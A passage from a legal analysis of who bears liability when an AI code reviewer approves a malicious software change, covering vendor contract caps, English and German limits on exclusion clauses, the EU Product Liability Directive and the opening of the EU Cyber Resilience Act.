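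Large customers often ask for a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches, and whoever negotiates this for the deploying firm may never have read the firm's contract with the AI vendor. If the firm has agreed to a $2 million breach cap with each of 15 customers, one malicious change could cost it the full $30 million while its claim against the vendor remains $108,000.

A statement about human review can be riskier for a supplier than a general promise of security. Before buying software, companies often send the supplier a questionnaire asking how it controls changes to its code. The invoicing firm may have answered, truthfully at the time, that a second engineer reviews every change before release. That answer becomes false if an administrator later enables AI approvals and removes the human requirement. If the contract includes the answer as a continuing promise, the wholesaler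 can sue for breach without proving that choosing the AI reviewer was careless.

The wholesaler must still show that the broken promise caused its loss. The firm could argue that a human would also have missed the malicious change, but it would need evidence beyond its own opinion. A simple precaution is to search existing contracts and questionnaires for such statements before turning on AI approvals, and tell customers if "review" may now mean review by software.

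### Limits on exclusion clauses in England and Germany

Courts in England and Germany can refuse to enforce some exclusions and caps even when both parties are companies. Under the main English statute, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. It can limit liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies to terms limiting liability for breach of contract when the customer deals on the supplier's written standard terms.

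The supplier has to prove that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. A court considers the parties' relative bargaining power and whether the customer could have bought elsewhere without the same term. For a fixed cap, it also considers the supplier's resources and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss. The $108,000 cap is therefore open to challenge if a wealthy vendor refused all negotiation and could have bought insurance cheaply. The low price would help the vendor's case, as would evidence that the customer had its own lawyers and insurance.

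German law is stricter about standard terms. The Civil Code invalidates a term that unreasonably disadvantages the other party, and the courts apply this between businesses too. A supplier cannot exclude liability for intentional harm in advance. In standard terms, it generally cannot exclude or cap liability for gross negligence either. Even for ordinary negligence, it cannot exclude liability for breaching duties essential to the contract, although it may limit compensation to damage that is foreseeable and typical for such a contract.

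If a cap fails this test, a German court will usually strike it out rather than reduce it to an acceptable level, and the ordinary rules, which set no maximum, then apply. American suppliers often add "to the maximum extent permitted by law" to save an overbroad clause, but this generally does not work in Germany. A supplier can avoid these controls by negotiating the term individually, but German courts expect it to have been genuinely willing to change the wording. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to relax the rules for contracts between large companies, so their position depends on whether that reform is in force.

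These rules may not help an invoicing firm in Berlin or London against its AI suppliers, because Anthropic's European customers accept Irish law and CodeRabbit's enterprise customers accept Californian law. Courts normally respect that choice when the businesses are in different countries, though the English Act still applies if a supplier imposed foreign law mainly to avoid it. Californian law has its own limits, and a later section covers how American courts treat liability caps in cases of gross negligence.

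The rules are more likely to apply to the firm's own sales contracts. If the Berlin firm sells to a German wholesaler on standard terms under German law, the wholesaler may be able to have the firm's liability cap set aside and claim its full loss. A Californian vendor's cap still limits the firm's claim against that vendor. Neither contract can take away an injured individual's rights under EU product liability law, which a later section covers.

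### Terms a buyer could negotiate

A large customer can try to change the standard contract. CodeRabbit lets the parties add terms to the order form. It rejects terms added in a customer's purchase order, even if CodeRabbit has signed it, so a concession written there may have no effect. Vendors do agree to extra terms when their customers need them. On its *Legal* page, for example, CodeRabbit offers a separate addendum to regulated financial firms, whose technology contracts must contain clauses listed in EU law.

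The most direct improvement would be a commitment to detect attacks. No vendor can sensibly promise to catch every malicious change, but it could more realistically agree to test the reviewer every quarter on an agreed set of harmful and harmless changes, with minimum scores on both. Including harmless changes would prevent a reviewer that objects to everything from passing. If the reviewer scored below either minimum, the customer could suspend approvals, get a refund or end the contract. CodeRabbit's standard contract forbids customers from disclosing benchmark results, so the customer would also need permission to show the scores to its insurer and its own customers.

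Logs matter because a firm cannot prove much without them. CodeRabbit says that its model providers process customer code under a zero-retention policy, which protects the code but may leave the provider with no copy of what its model read. CodeRabbit itself has no duty to back up customer data and may delete it without notice. A buyer could require the vendor to keep, for perhaps two years, a record of each approval that includes:

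- the exact version of the change that the reviewer read
- the model and the instructions it used
- every warning, including those the product discarded before posting its review

Notice of model changes would let the deploying firm repeat its tests before a new model can approve anything. Without notice, the firm may test one reviewer in September and unknowingly depend on another in November. The vendor may say that it replaces models too often to give 30 days' notice, and a quick replacement sometimes improves security. A workable compromise is to let the new model comment on code immediately but approve it only after the firm has agreed.

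A separate breach cap of ten times the yearly fees would let the invoicing firm recover at most $1.08 million, or 3.6% of a $30 million loss. A fixed cap of $5 million would cover about 17%. The vendor would want insurance for a liability that large, and the buyer should ask for proof of coverage. CodeRabbit's agreement says that section 13, on insurance, survives termination, but the agreement ends at section 12.

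The buyer should also exclude an attacker's code from the inputs and customer data covered by its indemnity to the vendor. The contract should make the vendor liable, up to the new cap, for malicious changes the review misses, even if the tool is sold "as is". Otherwise the vendor could agree to a $5 million cap and still owe nothing, because it never promised that the review would work.

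## EU product liability: which losses count and who is the manufacturer

Someone who loses family photos to a malicious update may have a strict liability claim under EU product liability law, but that law covers only some kinds of loss. The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024), which replaces a 1985 directive.

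### When the new rules start

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product and did not list lost data as a kind of damage. The attack on Todoist happened in November, so the new rules would not help its users.

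The start date is harder to apply to software because software keeps changing after its release. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product safety law does not define what is substantial for a given product, the directive applies a two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or increase the risk.

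Suppose a photo app came out in 2023 and a malicious update deletes its users' pictures in January 2027. The users would argue that the update made the app perform quite differently and made it more dangerous, because it now destroys photos instead of storing them. The firm could reply that it foresaw sabotaged updates in its risk assessment, or that a few malicious lines of code in a routine update do not make a new product. No court has had to decide this yet.

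Member states must also pass national laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve of the 27 member states had drafts and seven were at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that the government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. Northern Ireland must adopt the rules too, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

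In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the victim may have a claim against the state for missing the deadline. The same malicious update could therefore temporarily give a user in Berlin a claim that a user in Vienna does not have.

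### Programs are products, source code is not

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on a customer's own device, is accessed through the cloud or is sold as an online service. The invoicing firm cannot avoid the directive by arguing that it provides a service and never gives anyone a copy. A free app also counts if the firm supplies it in the course of business.

The legislators excluded information from what counts as a product, including "the mere source code of software". A pull request is text, so it is not a product, even if the code in it is malicious. Once the firm merges the change, builds the program and puts it into use, the malicious code is part of a product that can cause damage when it runs.

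Product liability is harder to apply to a malicious workflow, because the workflow may never become part of what customers use. After an attack like the one on Todoist, an injured user could not point to malicious code in the product and would have to argue that the online service as a whole was unsafe, perhaps because an attacker could get the keys to everyone's files from its build system.

### Which losses count

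Only individuals can claim, and only for three kinds of damage:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm | Worry or annoyance alone |
| Property | An individual's belongings, including those used partly for work | Belongings used only for work; the defective product itself |
| Data | Private data that the product destroys or corrupts | Data used for work, even partly; data that someone merely copies or leaks |

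Property used both privately and for work is covered, but data used for both is not. If a malicious update ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for both, she can claim for the laptop and the family pictures on it, but not for her client files. The legislators set a stricter rule for data because they feared too many lawsuits.

If a loss falls into one of the three categories, compensation covers all its financial consequences, such as medical bills, lost earnings or the cost of recovering files. There is no minimum loss, and national laws cannot cap compensation. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction from property claims disappears, which matters for photo apps and home devices, where most individual losses are small.

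Payment for pain, grief or other non-financial loss depends on national law. Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, found that Germany's draft allowed such payment under the country's general civil law. The Dutch draft did not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised, although the directive does. Member states are not supposed to be either more or less generous than the directive except where it lets them choose, so the omission could be challenged if a Dutch claimant relied on it.

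Companies cannot claim for their own losses, but they can sometimes take over an individual's claim. A health insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment may be able to recover the cost from the manufacturer if national law or the insurance contract transfers the patient's rights to the insurer. Consumer groups may also sue on behalf of many people, which could make a claim worthwhile when an update cost each of 100,000 users €40.

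### Four malicious updates

If an update to a photo app wipes a family's pictures, the family has lost private data and has a claim, though it may not be worth much. If the family has another copy, or the firm restores the pictures from its own backup at no charge, there may be no financial loss to compensate. If the only copies are gone, the family can recover the cost of trying to retrieve them. Whether it gets anything for the sentimental value depends on the country.

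A patient has the strongest claim if a malicious update stops their insulin pump from working and they end up in hospital. They can recover medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain where national law allows it. A court would also hold the pump to a high standard, because the directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which courts use to interpret them) single out life-sustaining medical devices as products from which people may expect particular safety. If the patient notices in time, switches to injections and stays well, the only loss is the pump, and they cannot recover that loss under the directive because it excludes damage to the defective product itself. They also could not recover it from a separate company that wrote the pump's software, because the directive excludes damage to a product caused by its own defective component.

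An update that leaks passwords does not by itself give users a claim under EU product liability law. The legislators distinguished leaks from the destruction of data and left compensation for leaks to data protection law, which a later section covers. A claim may arise from what a thief then does with the passwords. If the thief signs in and deletes a user's private files, that loss counts, though the user must still link the deletion to the leak. If the thief empties a bank account, the loss is purely financial and probably is not covered. Stolen cryptocurrency is less certain, because coverage may depend on whether national law treats it as property.

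The leak case is hardest when a user becomes ill. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but an infringement of privacy does not trigger liability "by itself". A user with a diagnosed anxiety disorder would argue that the claim is for the illness, not the leak. That seems the better reading, but the user would find it difficult to prove that this particular leak caused the illness, because most people have been affected by many leaks.

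If an update halts the wholesaler's business, the wholesaler has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely economic. A self-employed plumber who could not send invoices for a week would have no claim either, even as an individual, because the lost income does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reached the same conclusion about AI agents, finding that a company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The invoicing firm in the earlier example could not use the directive to recover any of its $30 million loss. But if the halted software controlled a conveyor belt that crushed a worker's hand, the worker would have a claim.

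### The deploying firm as manufacturer

The obvious defendant in all these cases is the company that shipped the update. Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it as if they had made it. The photo-app firm counts as the manufacturer even if contractors wrote most of the code. If a bank puts its brand on an app that a software house built, a customer may be able to sue both.

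A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A photo app with hidden instructions to destroy photos is defective. The user does not have to show how the instructions got into the app, whether an AI or a human approved them, or whether the firm's merge rules were reasonable. The attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the firm's liability to the user, though the firm may have other defences, which the next section covers.

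When a software manufacturer is outside the EU, as many are, the injured person can also claim against its importer or a representative it has formally appointed in the EU. If neither can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. These rules work well for imported physical goods, but an online service run from California may have no importer. A user in Lyon may then have a good claim but be able to enforce it only against the company in California.

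### Component or tool

The user may also want to sue the tool vendor, especially if the deploying firm has gone bankrupt. If a defective component made the finished product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker. Components include any physical or digital item that is part of a product or connected to it, as well as any "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions.

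An AI reviewer does not fit easily into the category of "related service". None of its code goes into the photo app. If the reviewer's vendor closed, the app would go on storing and sorting pictures as before, and only the developers would notice. The related services given as examples in the recitals all work while the customer is using the product: traffic data for a navigation system, health tracking through a device's sensors, remote temperature control for a fridge, and a voice assistant.

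A claimant could answer that modern software is never finished, because the firm sends out updates every week. The reviewer decides which changes may go into them, and the next update can hurt a user as easily as the first version could. The legislators extended liability to related services because they "determine the safety of the product just as much as" its other components. The same could be true of an AI reviewer whose approval is the last check before release.

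That argument would also cover a test program, a factory inspection camera and the software that turns source code into a working program. All of these affect safety, but nobody would call them parts of the product they help to make. The definition covers only items integrated into or connected with the product, and importance to safety is not enough. An AI reviewer that works only on the firm's repository is therefore most likely a production tool under the directive's wording.

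The answer changes if the reviewer is also part of the product the customer uses. Suppose the invoicing program lets customers install add-ons, and an AI check built into the program approves each one before it runs. The check performs a function of the product, so its maker is a component manufacturer. A vendor might sell nearly the same technology for reviewing code changes during development and for checking add-ons, but be exposed to liability as a manufacturer only for the second use.

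### Smoke alarms and code reviewers

The tool vendor could also be liable as the manufacturer of the reviewer, because the reviewer is software that the vendor sells and is therefore a product in its own right. The user need not have bought, used or heard of the reviewer, but would have to prove that it was defective and that this defect caused the loss of the photos.

The directive defines a defect by lack of safety, not by how well the product does its job. This makes it difficult to treat a reviewer as defective for missing bugs, since the reviewer itself does not delete anyone's pictures. The legislators dealt with a similar problem for safety equipment. Where a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", a court must take into account its failure to do so. Their example is a smoke alarm, which doesn't start fires but is dangerous if it fails to sound during one.

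A reviewer that approves a malicious change resembles an alarm that fails to sound, and if its approval counts towards the merge rule, it also helps the change get merged. A court can consider the vendor's warnings as part of how the vendor presents the product, but under the directive a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

The first argument against extending the rule to AI reviewers rests on the word "purpose". People install smoke alarms to warn of fire, whereas firms buy AI reviewers to clear a backlog, keep code consistent and catch ordinary mistakes. Most bugs these tools catch would never have injured anyone or destroyed private data. A rule that covered every tool that sometimes prevents damage would also cover spelling checkers in hospitals.

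The test for a defect is another obstacle, because it depends on the safety that the public at large may expect, considering the people for whom the product is meant. Users of a photo app do not know that an AI reviewer exists, and the professionals who buy the reviewer know that it misses things. One missed attack is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Missing something crude that competing products reliably caught would be stronger evidence, although the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

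Failure of purpose is also only one of several circumstances a court considers, so a court that applied the rule would not have to find a defect. The outcome probably depends on what the vendor sold. A general reviewer that leaves comments is not much like a smoke alarm, but a product advertised as a guard against sabotage, with authority to approve changes on its own, is much closer to one. A vendor that wants to stay outside the rule has reason to avoid such advertising, even if its product is good at detecting attacks.

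A company that develops a product for its own use counts as the manufacturer, even if it never sells the product. Doist is therefore the manufacturer of Doistbot, its in-house AI reviewer. This rarely matters to users, who can already sue the same company over its app.

### The model inside the reviewer

The language model fits the definition of a component of the AI reviewer much better than the reviewer fits the definition of a component of the photo app. The reviewer cannot review anything without a model. Even if the model provider runs the model on its own servers and calls it a service, it is a related service and therefore a component.

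The model provider is liable to the photo-app user as a component maker only if the model was defective, it made the reviewer defective, and the reviewer's defect caused the loss of the photos. This claim fails if a court decides that the reviewer was not defective, for example because the smoke-alarm rule does not apply.

The model may not be defective even if the AI reviewer built on it is. A general-purpose model has many uses, such as writing emails and translating text, so preventing damage is not its very purpose. The provider would also argue that the vendor chose the instructions and decided which warnings to show. A claimant has a better case against a provider that trained or advertised a model specifically for finding malicious code, or whose model failed to follow an explicit instruction to look for it.

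Liability for a defective model also depends on who selected it. GitHub controls the integration of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it combines under the Copilot name, so it is liable for a defective model as part of its own product. CodeRabbit's self-hosted customers connect the tool to their own account with a model provider. A manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands, so CodeRabbit could argue that the model was outside its control. The directive's recitals suggest that, if this argument succeeded, an injured person could still sue the model provider directly, provided the model is a product in its own right.

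### Open-source code

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer maintains a library for resizing pictures and lets an AI reviewer approve changes to it. The reviewer approves a malicious change, the photo-app firm includes that version in an update, and users lose their photos. The volunteer is not liable under the directive, and publishing the library in an open repository does not change that.

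The photo-app firm is liable for the whole loss. Because it built the library into a commercial product, it is responsible for defects in code that it did not write and may never have read. The volunteer is not a liable manufacturer, so the firm cannot recover the money from the volunteer on that basis. It would need another legal basis, and open-source licences usually disclaim all liability. The firm's practical protection is to examine new versions of the library before shipping them, which may mean more work for its own AI reviewer.

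The exclusion depends on how someone supplies the software, so an open licence alone is not enough. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does taking users' personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Non-profit organisations are normally outside the directive, but they can also engage in commercial activity. A company such as Snowflake, which publishes a free connector so that customers can use its paid database, would find it hard to argue that the connector is unrelated to its business.

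It may be hard to tell whether the directive's open-source exemption covers open AI models, some of which Todoist uses in its reviewer. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. A model might not meet that description if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced) but keeps the training code private or restricts who may use the model. Even if the model meets it, the developer would have to show that the release was outside a commercial activity, and companies often publish such models for free while selling hosting or more capable versions.

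## EU product liability: proof, defences and recovering the cost from others

Suppose a firm releases a photo app in mid-December 2026, just after the new rules start to apply. In March 2027 the firm's AI reviewer approves a malicious change, and the next update deletes the only copies of a Berlin family's pictures. The family pay €600 for a failed attempt to recover the files and want the money back. They must prove that they suffered damage, that the app was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

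### The claim against the app maker

To prove the damage, the family have to show that the deleted pictures once existed, which may take some work. The app maker probably has records of how many files each account held, and the family can ask the court to order the firm to produce them.

The defect is easier to prove. Under the EU's 2024 directive, a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A photo app that deletes pictures when someone opens it is a close equivalent. The app maker could argue that the family deleted the pictures themselves, but this would not be very convincing if thousands of other users lost theirs on the same day.

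Once a claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. According to the official reasons in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German federal government's bill to put the directive into national law, this presumption covers only the link between the defect and the loss of the pictures. The family must prove the link between the lost pictures and the €600 under the ordinary rules. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee made its own recommendation on the bill before the October vote, so the law as passed may differ in places from the government's text.

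The app maker can rebut these presumptions, for example by showing that the family's phone had failed. If it cannot, the family may win without anyone mentioning an AI reviewer in court. The review matters if the app maker is bankrupt and the family sue the tool vendor over a defect in the reviewer, or if the app maker pays and then tries to recover the money.

### Getting hold of the review records

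A family cannot know what an AI reviewer read in March 2027 or what it was checking for. The directive lets them ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if they first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. In Germany, they can ask only after filing the lawsuit. The German government expects that a coherent account will usually be enough if there are concrete signs that the claim has some probability of being right.

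The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can order a defendant to compile a new document from information it holds. It can also require evidence in an easily understood form, so the family could get a timeline of the review instead of 40,000 lines of log data. A vendor cannot refuse to reveal its reviewer's instructions merely by calling them a trade secret, because the court can restrict who reads them or accept a redacted version. The app maker could also seek disclosure from the family, such as evidence that they still have the pictures on an old laptop.

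Four kinds of record would matter most:

| Record | What it could prove | Whom its absence hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (prompts) given to the reviewer | Whether anyone told it to look for harmful changes, and who wrote that instruction | A model provider that wants to blame the instructions; an app maker that wants to blame the vendor |
| Model version | Whose model read the change, and what to retest | Anyone claiming against the model provider |
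| Approval log | Which version of the change the reviewer read, what it flagged and when it approved | Anyone claiming against the vendor |
| Merge settings | Whether the change could have merged without the AI approval, and whether a person also had to approve | The app maker, if it cannot show that the AI approval made a difference |

The app maker usually has the merge settings, while the vendor has the instructions and any warnings its product discarded. The directive's disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the lawsuit, and what outsiders must disclose depends on national law. The family therefore have a reason to sue the vendor as well, but they need a plausible case against it before they can see the records that would best support that case.

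Countries also differ on how much work a court can demand. Covington found that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order newly compiled documents. Finland's draft only lets courts decide how a party presents existing evidence, and rules out fines or bailiffs to enforce the order. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, objected that the federal government had underestimated the burden on judges. The government's estimate assumed that parties would request disclosure in only 10% of cases and that each request would take a court 30 minutes on average, which seems much too short for a dispute about a language model's logs.

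### When the records are missing

If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives a vendor a strong reason to obey a disclosure order, but not to keep records. The German government says the disclosure rules cover only evidence that already exists and create no new duty to document anything. A vendor that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days may therefore be safer from this presumption than one that keeps them for two years and then resists handing them over.

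Deleting records is still risky. National courts may draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence to defeat a claim. A defendant must also prove its own defences, which is difficult without logs. And a product that cannot log its operation is presumed defective if EU or national law requires that ability.

That last presumption is part of a wider one for breaches of mandatory safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. The claimant must show that the product breached a requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. Reed Smith goes further, warning that courts may presume a defect if a company cannot show that it followed the required security processes. This seems too broad as a general rule, because the directive makes the claimant prove the breach. It is more convincing where the company lacks a document that the law required it to keep.

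The family's other route is the presumption for excessive difficulty. It applies if, even after disclosure, they would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, but can show that what they cannot prove is likely. The recitals list machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as sources of such difficulty. The family must argue that their difficulties are excessive, but they do not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works. The German federal government treats this rule more as a lower standard of proof than as a presumption.

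Suppose the vendor's logs show that the reviewer read the code that deleted the pictures and approved it without comment. The vendor has since retired the model, so nobody can repeat the review. A court could easily accept that the family face excessive difficulties, but they would still have to show that the reviewer was probably defective. The lower standard of proof does not change how much safety people are entitled to expect from a reviewer, so one missed change is still weak evidence of a defect.

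If the vendor fixes the reviewer before the trial, courts can treat the fix as evidence of a defect, though not as the only evidence, according to Reed Smith. The recitals are slightly more favourable to defendants. They state that releasing an update does not in itself show that the previous version was defective, so a vendor need not leave a known weakness in place for fear of losing the case.

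### Defences based on when and how the defect arose

A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence is not available if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, which includes an update that it supplies or agrees to let someone else supply. An app maker that merges a malicious change and ships it to its users therefore cannot rely on the fact that the app was harmless in December and became dangerous only in March.

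The app maker might instead claim that it never released the malicious update. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it did not put on the market, and the recitals apply this to products that somebody else removed from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. If the attacker had stolen the app maker's release credentials and sent the update straight to users, it would be reasonable to compare this to theft from a factory. The comparison is much weaker when the attacker deceived the firm into releasing the update itself, through its own AI reviewer's approval and its own build and release systems.

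The difference between those two attacks also exposes a problem in the German bill. Under the directive, the manufacturer loses the defence for later defects only if the software that caused them was within its control. Under the German government's wording, the manufacturer loses that defence if the defect comes from software and the manufacturer still controls the product. The Bundesrat wanted the bill to say that the cause itself must be within the manufacturer's control, but the government thought a cross-reference already made this clear. Read literally, the German wording could make the app maker liable for an update it neither wrote nor approved. The family might reach the same result under the directive by arguing that the app was unsafe from the start because it could accept an attacker's updates.

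### Blaming the attacker or the user

The app maker cannot reduce what it owes the family by blaming the attacker. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains liable in full. The recitals apply this rule specifically to a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The app maker can still sue the attacker, but it will recover money only if the attacker is found and can pay.

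The family's own fault can reduce or defeat the claim. The recitals' example is a user who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Here, installing the update caused the damage, so the example would apply only if the family had also ignored a later repair. If the app maker issued one on the second day and the app did not delete the pictures until the tenth, a family that ignored repeated warnings might receive less. The app maker could also argue that the family should have kept another copy, but a court is less likely to accept this if the firm advertised the app as a safe place to keep family photos.

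Victims must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. This period may start later for the vendor than for the app maker, because the family may not learn whose reviewer it was until the app maker discloses its records. Victims must also sue within ten years of the product's release, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Ordinary updates do not restart this ten- or 25-year period. If a malicious update wiped the same app's pictures in January 2037, victims would be too late unless they could show that the update, or an earlier one, had substantially modified the app.

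### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew. This defence fails if the AI reviewer missed something that a person would have seen. Todoist's chief executive said a junior developer would have raised the alarm about the attacker's changes. A firm that had said the same in a case about wiped photos would have conceded that the defect could be discovered.

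A better-hidden change does not help the app maker much either. The defence depends on whether discovery was possible, and an expert could still have found the change by reading the code, even if the firm could not afford to have an expert read every change.

The tool vendor has a slightly better chance, because the alleged defect would be a weakness in the reviewer, not the malicious code. The vendor would have to show that nobody could have discovered that weakness at the relevant time. Vendors already warn customers that their reviewers miss problems, so they can hardly claim the general risk was unknown. A new, specific weakness in a model might qualify, but only for a while. The German government says a manufacturer that keeps control of its product is expected to follow developments in science and technology and correct defects that later become discoverable. Once researchers publish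 the weakness, a vendor that runs its reviewer online can no longer rely on what was known when it launched the product.

Member states may choose not to offer this defence. Covington's August 2026 survey found that Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had kept it, some with exceptions for particular industries. Germany's exceptions include certain genetically modified products. Finland's draft leaves the defence out, as its existing law does. A country can later remove the defence only for specific types of product and with a public-interest justification, and it must notify the European Commission and wait up to six months. A government could try to remove it for AI systems. Removal would matter most in claims over an unfamiliar failure of a model, since the defence rarely helps a firm that ships malicious code.

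If the model is a component of the reviewer, the model provider has its own defence where the reviewer's defect came from the reviewer's design or from instructions that the vendor gave the provider. The provider would argue that the vendor designed the reviewer without prompting the model to look for sabotage. That is a strong argument about design, but it is less clear that a prompt sent to a running model counts as an instruction to its manufacturer, since the directive's wording better fits a customer's specifications for a custom-made part.

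### Each liable company owes the whole amount

If several companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, their liability is joint and several, which means the family can claim the whole €600 from any of them but collect it only once. The family do not have to work out how much of the loss came from the app, the reviewer or the model, and if one company goes bankrupt, they can still claim from another liable company that can pay. According to Covington, Denmark's draft would also make distributors liable unless they prove that they were not at fault, and they could be liable even for carelessness earlier in the supply chain.

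A contract cannot exclude or limit liability under the directive. The app's terms might cap the firm's liability at the price of a subscription, but the cap would not affect the family's claim. If the vendor is liable to the family, it cannot use the cap in its contract with the app maker against them. National law cannot cap liability either, so Germany is abolishing its €85 million ceiling on a manufacturer's liability for personal injury.

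These protections apply to the injured person. A company that has paid can seek reimbursement from the other liable companies, but national law decides how much it gets. The German bill divides the cost according to the circumstances, above all who mainly caused the damage. The German government wants the final cost to fall on the manufacturer best able to avoid the defect. It also says that the rule against blaming third parties does not apply between the liable companies. The vendor could therefore argue that the attacker got in because the app maker had protected its developers' accounts poorly.

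Recourse under the directive also requires the other company to be liable to the victim. An AI reviewer is probably a production tool rather than part of the app, and a court may not consider it defective. If the reviewer's vendor is not liable to the victim, the directive gives the app maker no claim against the vendor, and the app maker has to rely on their contract.

### Waiving recourse against small software suppliers

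The directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree in advance to waive recourse against that company if the software proves defective. Under the EU's definition, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. These figures include partner and linked companies, so a tiny subsidiary of a large group may not qualify. The supplier's size is assessed at the time it put the software on the market, so later growth does not remove the protection.

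Suppose a company of 20 people sells the photo app's picture-resizing component, and a malicious change in that component deletes the family's pictures. The waiver stops the app maker from recovering the compensation it paid from the small company, but does not stop the family from suing that company directly.

Covington found that the German and Slovak drafts omit this rule. The German government considers it unnecessary because companies of any size can already waive recourse against each other, as long as the victim loses nothing. On that view, a large vendor may also cap or exclude recourse.

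The German view is probably right, because the directive leaves recourse to national law and bans limits on liability only in relation to the injured person. The EU's Court of Justice has not decided the point, however. An app maker facing such a cap could argue that waivers for large suppliers are invalid, because legislators would have had no reason to write a rule limited to small suppliers if any supplier could obtain a waiver. A court that agreed might also reject caps, which are partial waivers. That would shift a lot of the cost from deploying firms to large vendors and model providers.

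### How the cap changes who pays

Suppose the update cost 100,000 users €40 each, and the app maker compensates them in full, paying €4 million. A court decides that the vendor was also liable to the users and should bear 30%, or €1.2 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at €100,000 and the cap covers recourse, the app maker recovers only that amount and bears €3.9 million. Without the cap, it would have borne €2.8 million. The cap doesn't change what the users receive, but it moves €1.1 million of the cost from the vendor to the app maker.

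The result may change if the users sue the vendor first. The vendor then has to pay the full €4 million and can recover the app maker's 70% share, so it bears €1.2 million. Its liability cap may not help, because a cap normally limits what the vendor owes the app maker and does not oblige the app maker to reimburse it. An indemnity from the app maker would help more, because if it covered this claim and a court enforced it, the app maker would have to repay the entire €4 million.

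In Germany, the app maker could try to avoid the cap by relying on the users' own rights. A company that pays more than its share takes over the victim's claim against the other liable companies, up to the amount they owe it in recourse. The German bill also protects victims' legal successors from contract terms that reduce their rights, so the app maker might argue that it is such a successor and that the cap doesn't bind it. This argument probably fails, because the app maker takes over the claim only up to the amount it could recover from the vendor, which it has agreed to limit to €100,000.

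## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: duties, reporting and fines

The Cyber Resilience Act lets public authorities act against a firm that sells insecure software even if nobody has been harmed, whereas the claims covered so far begin after someone has suffered a loss. The Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets minimum security rules for software and connected hardware. It has no rule on AI reviewers, but several of its duties affect how a firm may decide which changes go into its product.

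### Which products, and from when

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that someone supplies commercially in the EU and that is likely to connect to a device or network. A product includes any remote data processing it needs to function, such as the server behind a phone app, if the manufacturer developed that software or had it developed. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The Act applies whether or not the product is free and wherever the manufacturer is based.

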